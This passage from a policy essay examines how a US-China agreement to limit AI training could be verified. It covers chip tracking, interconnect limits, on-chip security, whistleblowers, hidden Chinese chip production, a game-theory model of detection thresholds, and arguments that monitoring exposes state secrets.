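| Security features inside chips | What each chip has run, or where it is | Current versions probably insecure |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know | Ready, but nobody knows how well it would work |

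Scher and Thiergart estimated the waiting times in November 2024, assuming strong political support. A register would initially be missing many chips, because as far as they knew nobody had centrally tracked the millions of AI chips already in use. China's smuggled chips would be especially hard to find, since their owners have avoided leaving records.

Slow connections between groups of chips are the most practical way to limit training without reading anyone's code. An operator might link 128 chips with fast connections but let very little data pass between that group and the next. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, but could not efficiently share the updates that a large training run needs. The restriction would also hamper some permitted work, such as generating video.

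Inspectors would learn more from records of chip use, but checking those records would also expose more sensitive information. An operator would log its work, and a trusted data centre would repeat randomly chosen parts to see whether the results matched. The data centre would need the model's weights and code, which are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets. It could in principle keep these secret and report only whether the log was true. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting country supply and secure the machines while the inspected country controls everything that leaves the building.

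Security features inside chips could automate some of the verification, and several companies already sell chips with versions of them. But lone researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security of leading companies' hardware, and a government would have far more resources as well as physical possession of the chips. If the features proved faulty, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

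Verification through whistleblowers needs no new hardware. The published list of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 has 287 names, and Google's list for Gemini has 1,254, so a large secret project would depend on many people keeping quiet. Baker and colleagues propose rewards, anonymous reporting and regular meetings between staff and inspectors. These would probably work better in the United States than in China, where reporting a state secret to foreigners is far more dangerous. The method will also become less effective everywhere as AI does more of the laboratories' work and fewer people need to know about a project.

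### How small a violation matters

Satellites can find the largest data centres, but a country could cheat by using many smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. Developers are also learning to train one model across distant sites, so 20 clusters of 5,000 chips could do much of the work of one with 100,000. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres.

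Inspectors can miss a few thousand chips without much harm if the compute limit is high, but not if it is low. At 40 percent of their top speed, 5,000 hidden H100s could perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, in about six days, but they would need nearly 16 years to perform 10^27. Twenty such clusters could reach 10^27 in under ten months if they lost no efficiency by working together.

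The same was true of missiles. A few hidden launchers would hardly have changed the balance when each side had about 2,000, but they would have been decisive if the superpowers had agreed to keep only ten missiles each.

### Chips that China makes itself

Foreign suppliers' records give Washington a rough check on China's imported chips. Nvidia knows how many it has sold and to whom, and TSMC knows how many processors it has made. A Chinese declaration that left out a large legal purchase would not match those records. The records also show how many chips are missing, though not where every smuggled chip ended up.

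Huawei's chips increasingly have no such foreign record. SMIC makes the processors, CXMT is starting to supply the memory, and Chinese customers buy the finished chips, so Beijing could tell all of them what to report. American officials seem to have badly underestimated this output in 2025. If Beijing hid only 5 percent of what Huawei makes in 2026, it would have the equivalent of 44,000 H100s. Running at 30 percent of their top speed, these could perform about 10^26 operations in 90 days, a hundred times the MIRI limit.

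Foreign records of chipmaking machines would still show roughly how many chips a factory could make, though not how many it did make. They too will become less useful as China builds its own machines. Scher and Thiergart warn that many proposed checks work only if nobody can make AI chips in secret, and they urge governments to start tracking production early.

Inspectors could make up for the missing sales records by counting chips at the factory gate, as they counted missiles at Votkinsk. China would presumably want equal access to the factories that supply American companies. The most important of these belong to TSMC, and many are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. Beijing also has little reason to trust Nvidia's count of American companies' chips, so supplier records were never a check both sides could rely on.

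Domestic production also weakens the checks built into chips. Washington could not easily trust a security feature that a Chinese company had designed and made, and Beijing would have the same doubt about one from Nvidia. Baker and colleagues think separate monitoring devices would be easier for both sides to trust, because engineers could keep them simple and inspect the designs together.

### How much monitoring an agreement needs

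In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips during a 36-month pause, so the time the follower would need to catch up by cheating falls from 12 months at the start to 7.1 months by month 18. Monitoring must reveal the cheating early enough for the leader to start work again within that time.

In the base case, each country scores 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully scores 3.2. If the other side catches it in time, both return to the race and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 percent, because

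0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5

Cost also limits monitoring, because neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 points each gains from the agreement. At Gan's cost figure, that budget gives a 32 percent chance of detection only if inspectors have at least 6.89 months to find the cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that, monitoring with a 32 percent chance of detection costs more than the agreement is worth.

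| Case | Shortest workable catch-up time | Cooperation can hold until |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 5.44 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | Month 31.8 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 7.89 months | Month 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 months | Month 10.9 |
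| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never |

Matched safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 percent, so each country has more to lose by cheating and will pay more to prevent it. Cheaper monitoring lets inspectors monitor more closely for the same money. In that case cooperation does not break down at month 31.8. By then so little of the pause remains that a country that cheated could not catch up before it ended, and the model no longer applies.

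Other reasonable assumptions would greatly change Gan's dates. The base case assumes a 40 percent risk of catastrophe if both countries race, but Gan's own simulation of a race gives 80 percent. With the simulated risks, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, because before month 6.1 a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather fall behind than restart. If unrestrained development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, cooperation ends almost at once.

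A 32 percent chance of detection would also be hard to defend in the US Senate. It may deter a calculating opponent, but one who cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. Catching nine in ten violations within 12 months would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country is willing to buy in the base case. Both would pay for that much only if monitoring cost less than a third of its base-case price.

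The model also leaves out the problem that Coe and Vaynman emphasise, that monitoring gives away secrets. If each country valued those secrets at three-quarters of what it spent on monitoring, the agreement could not begin.

### Whether better monitoring can make agreement harder

Mark Daley (2026), chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring can reduce the chance of an agreement. He starts with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Scientists could not settle the number, because each government was judging how much doubt it could accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which would have required inspections.

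For AI, Daley expects the problems to make one another worse. Software that detects a forbidden training run can also reveal a laboratory's schedule, its shortages and which data centres serve the armed forces. A government may also store the data and learn more from it later with better AI. Fearing this, the inspected country provides less. The other side then has more doubts, and opponents of the treaty use them to demand stricter checks, which expose more secrets.

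Opponents of a nuclear test ban had real grounds for doubting that it could be verified, because an explosion in a large enough underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal. They assumed that hiding a test this way would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. Daley expects similar arguments about hidden data centres and more efficient training methods.

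His argument is strongest for monitoring that collects a lot of data and uses software to interpret it. Monitoring can also be improved by collecting less. At Soviet bases that had switched from a banned missile to a permitted one, American inspectors could identify the missile inside a canister without opening it by measuring the pattern of neutrons outside. Under START, covers over the warheads let inspectors count them while seeing almost nothing else. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such methods make cheating easier to detect without giving an attacker much more help. Satellites can also improve the odds of detection without requiring new access, although the inspected country cannot control what else they reveal.

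Daley wants AI monitoring to work in this way, so that the inspected country can check exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this requirement "filterability" and considers it unproven against a determined government. He is probably right about training records, because today's chips are insecure and the trusted data centres do not exist. Counting chips is different. It would reveal how much compute a country has and roughly where, which is sensitive, but the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were.

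The two governments could test how much a check reveals before they agree on any limit. Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and much of their work went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley thinks trials for AI will need to be much shorter. American and Chinese engineers could begin with one data centre in each country, counting the chips and then trying to learn as much as possible from their records.
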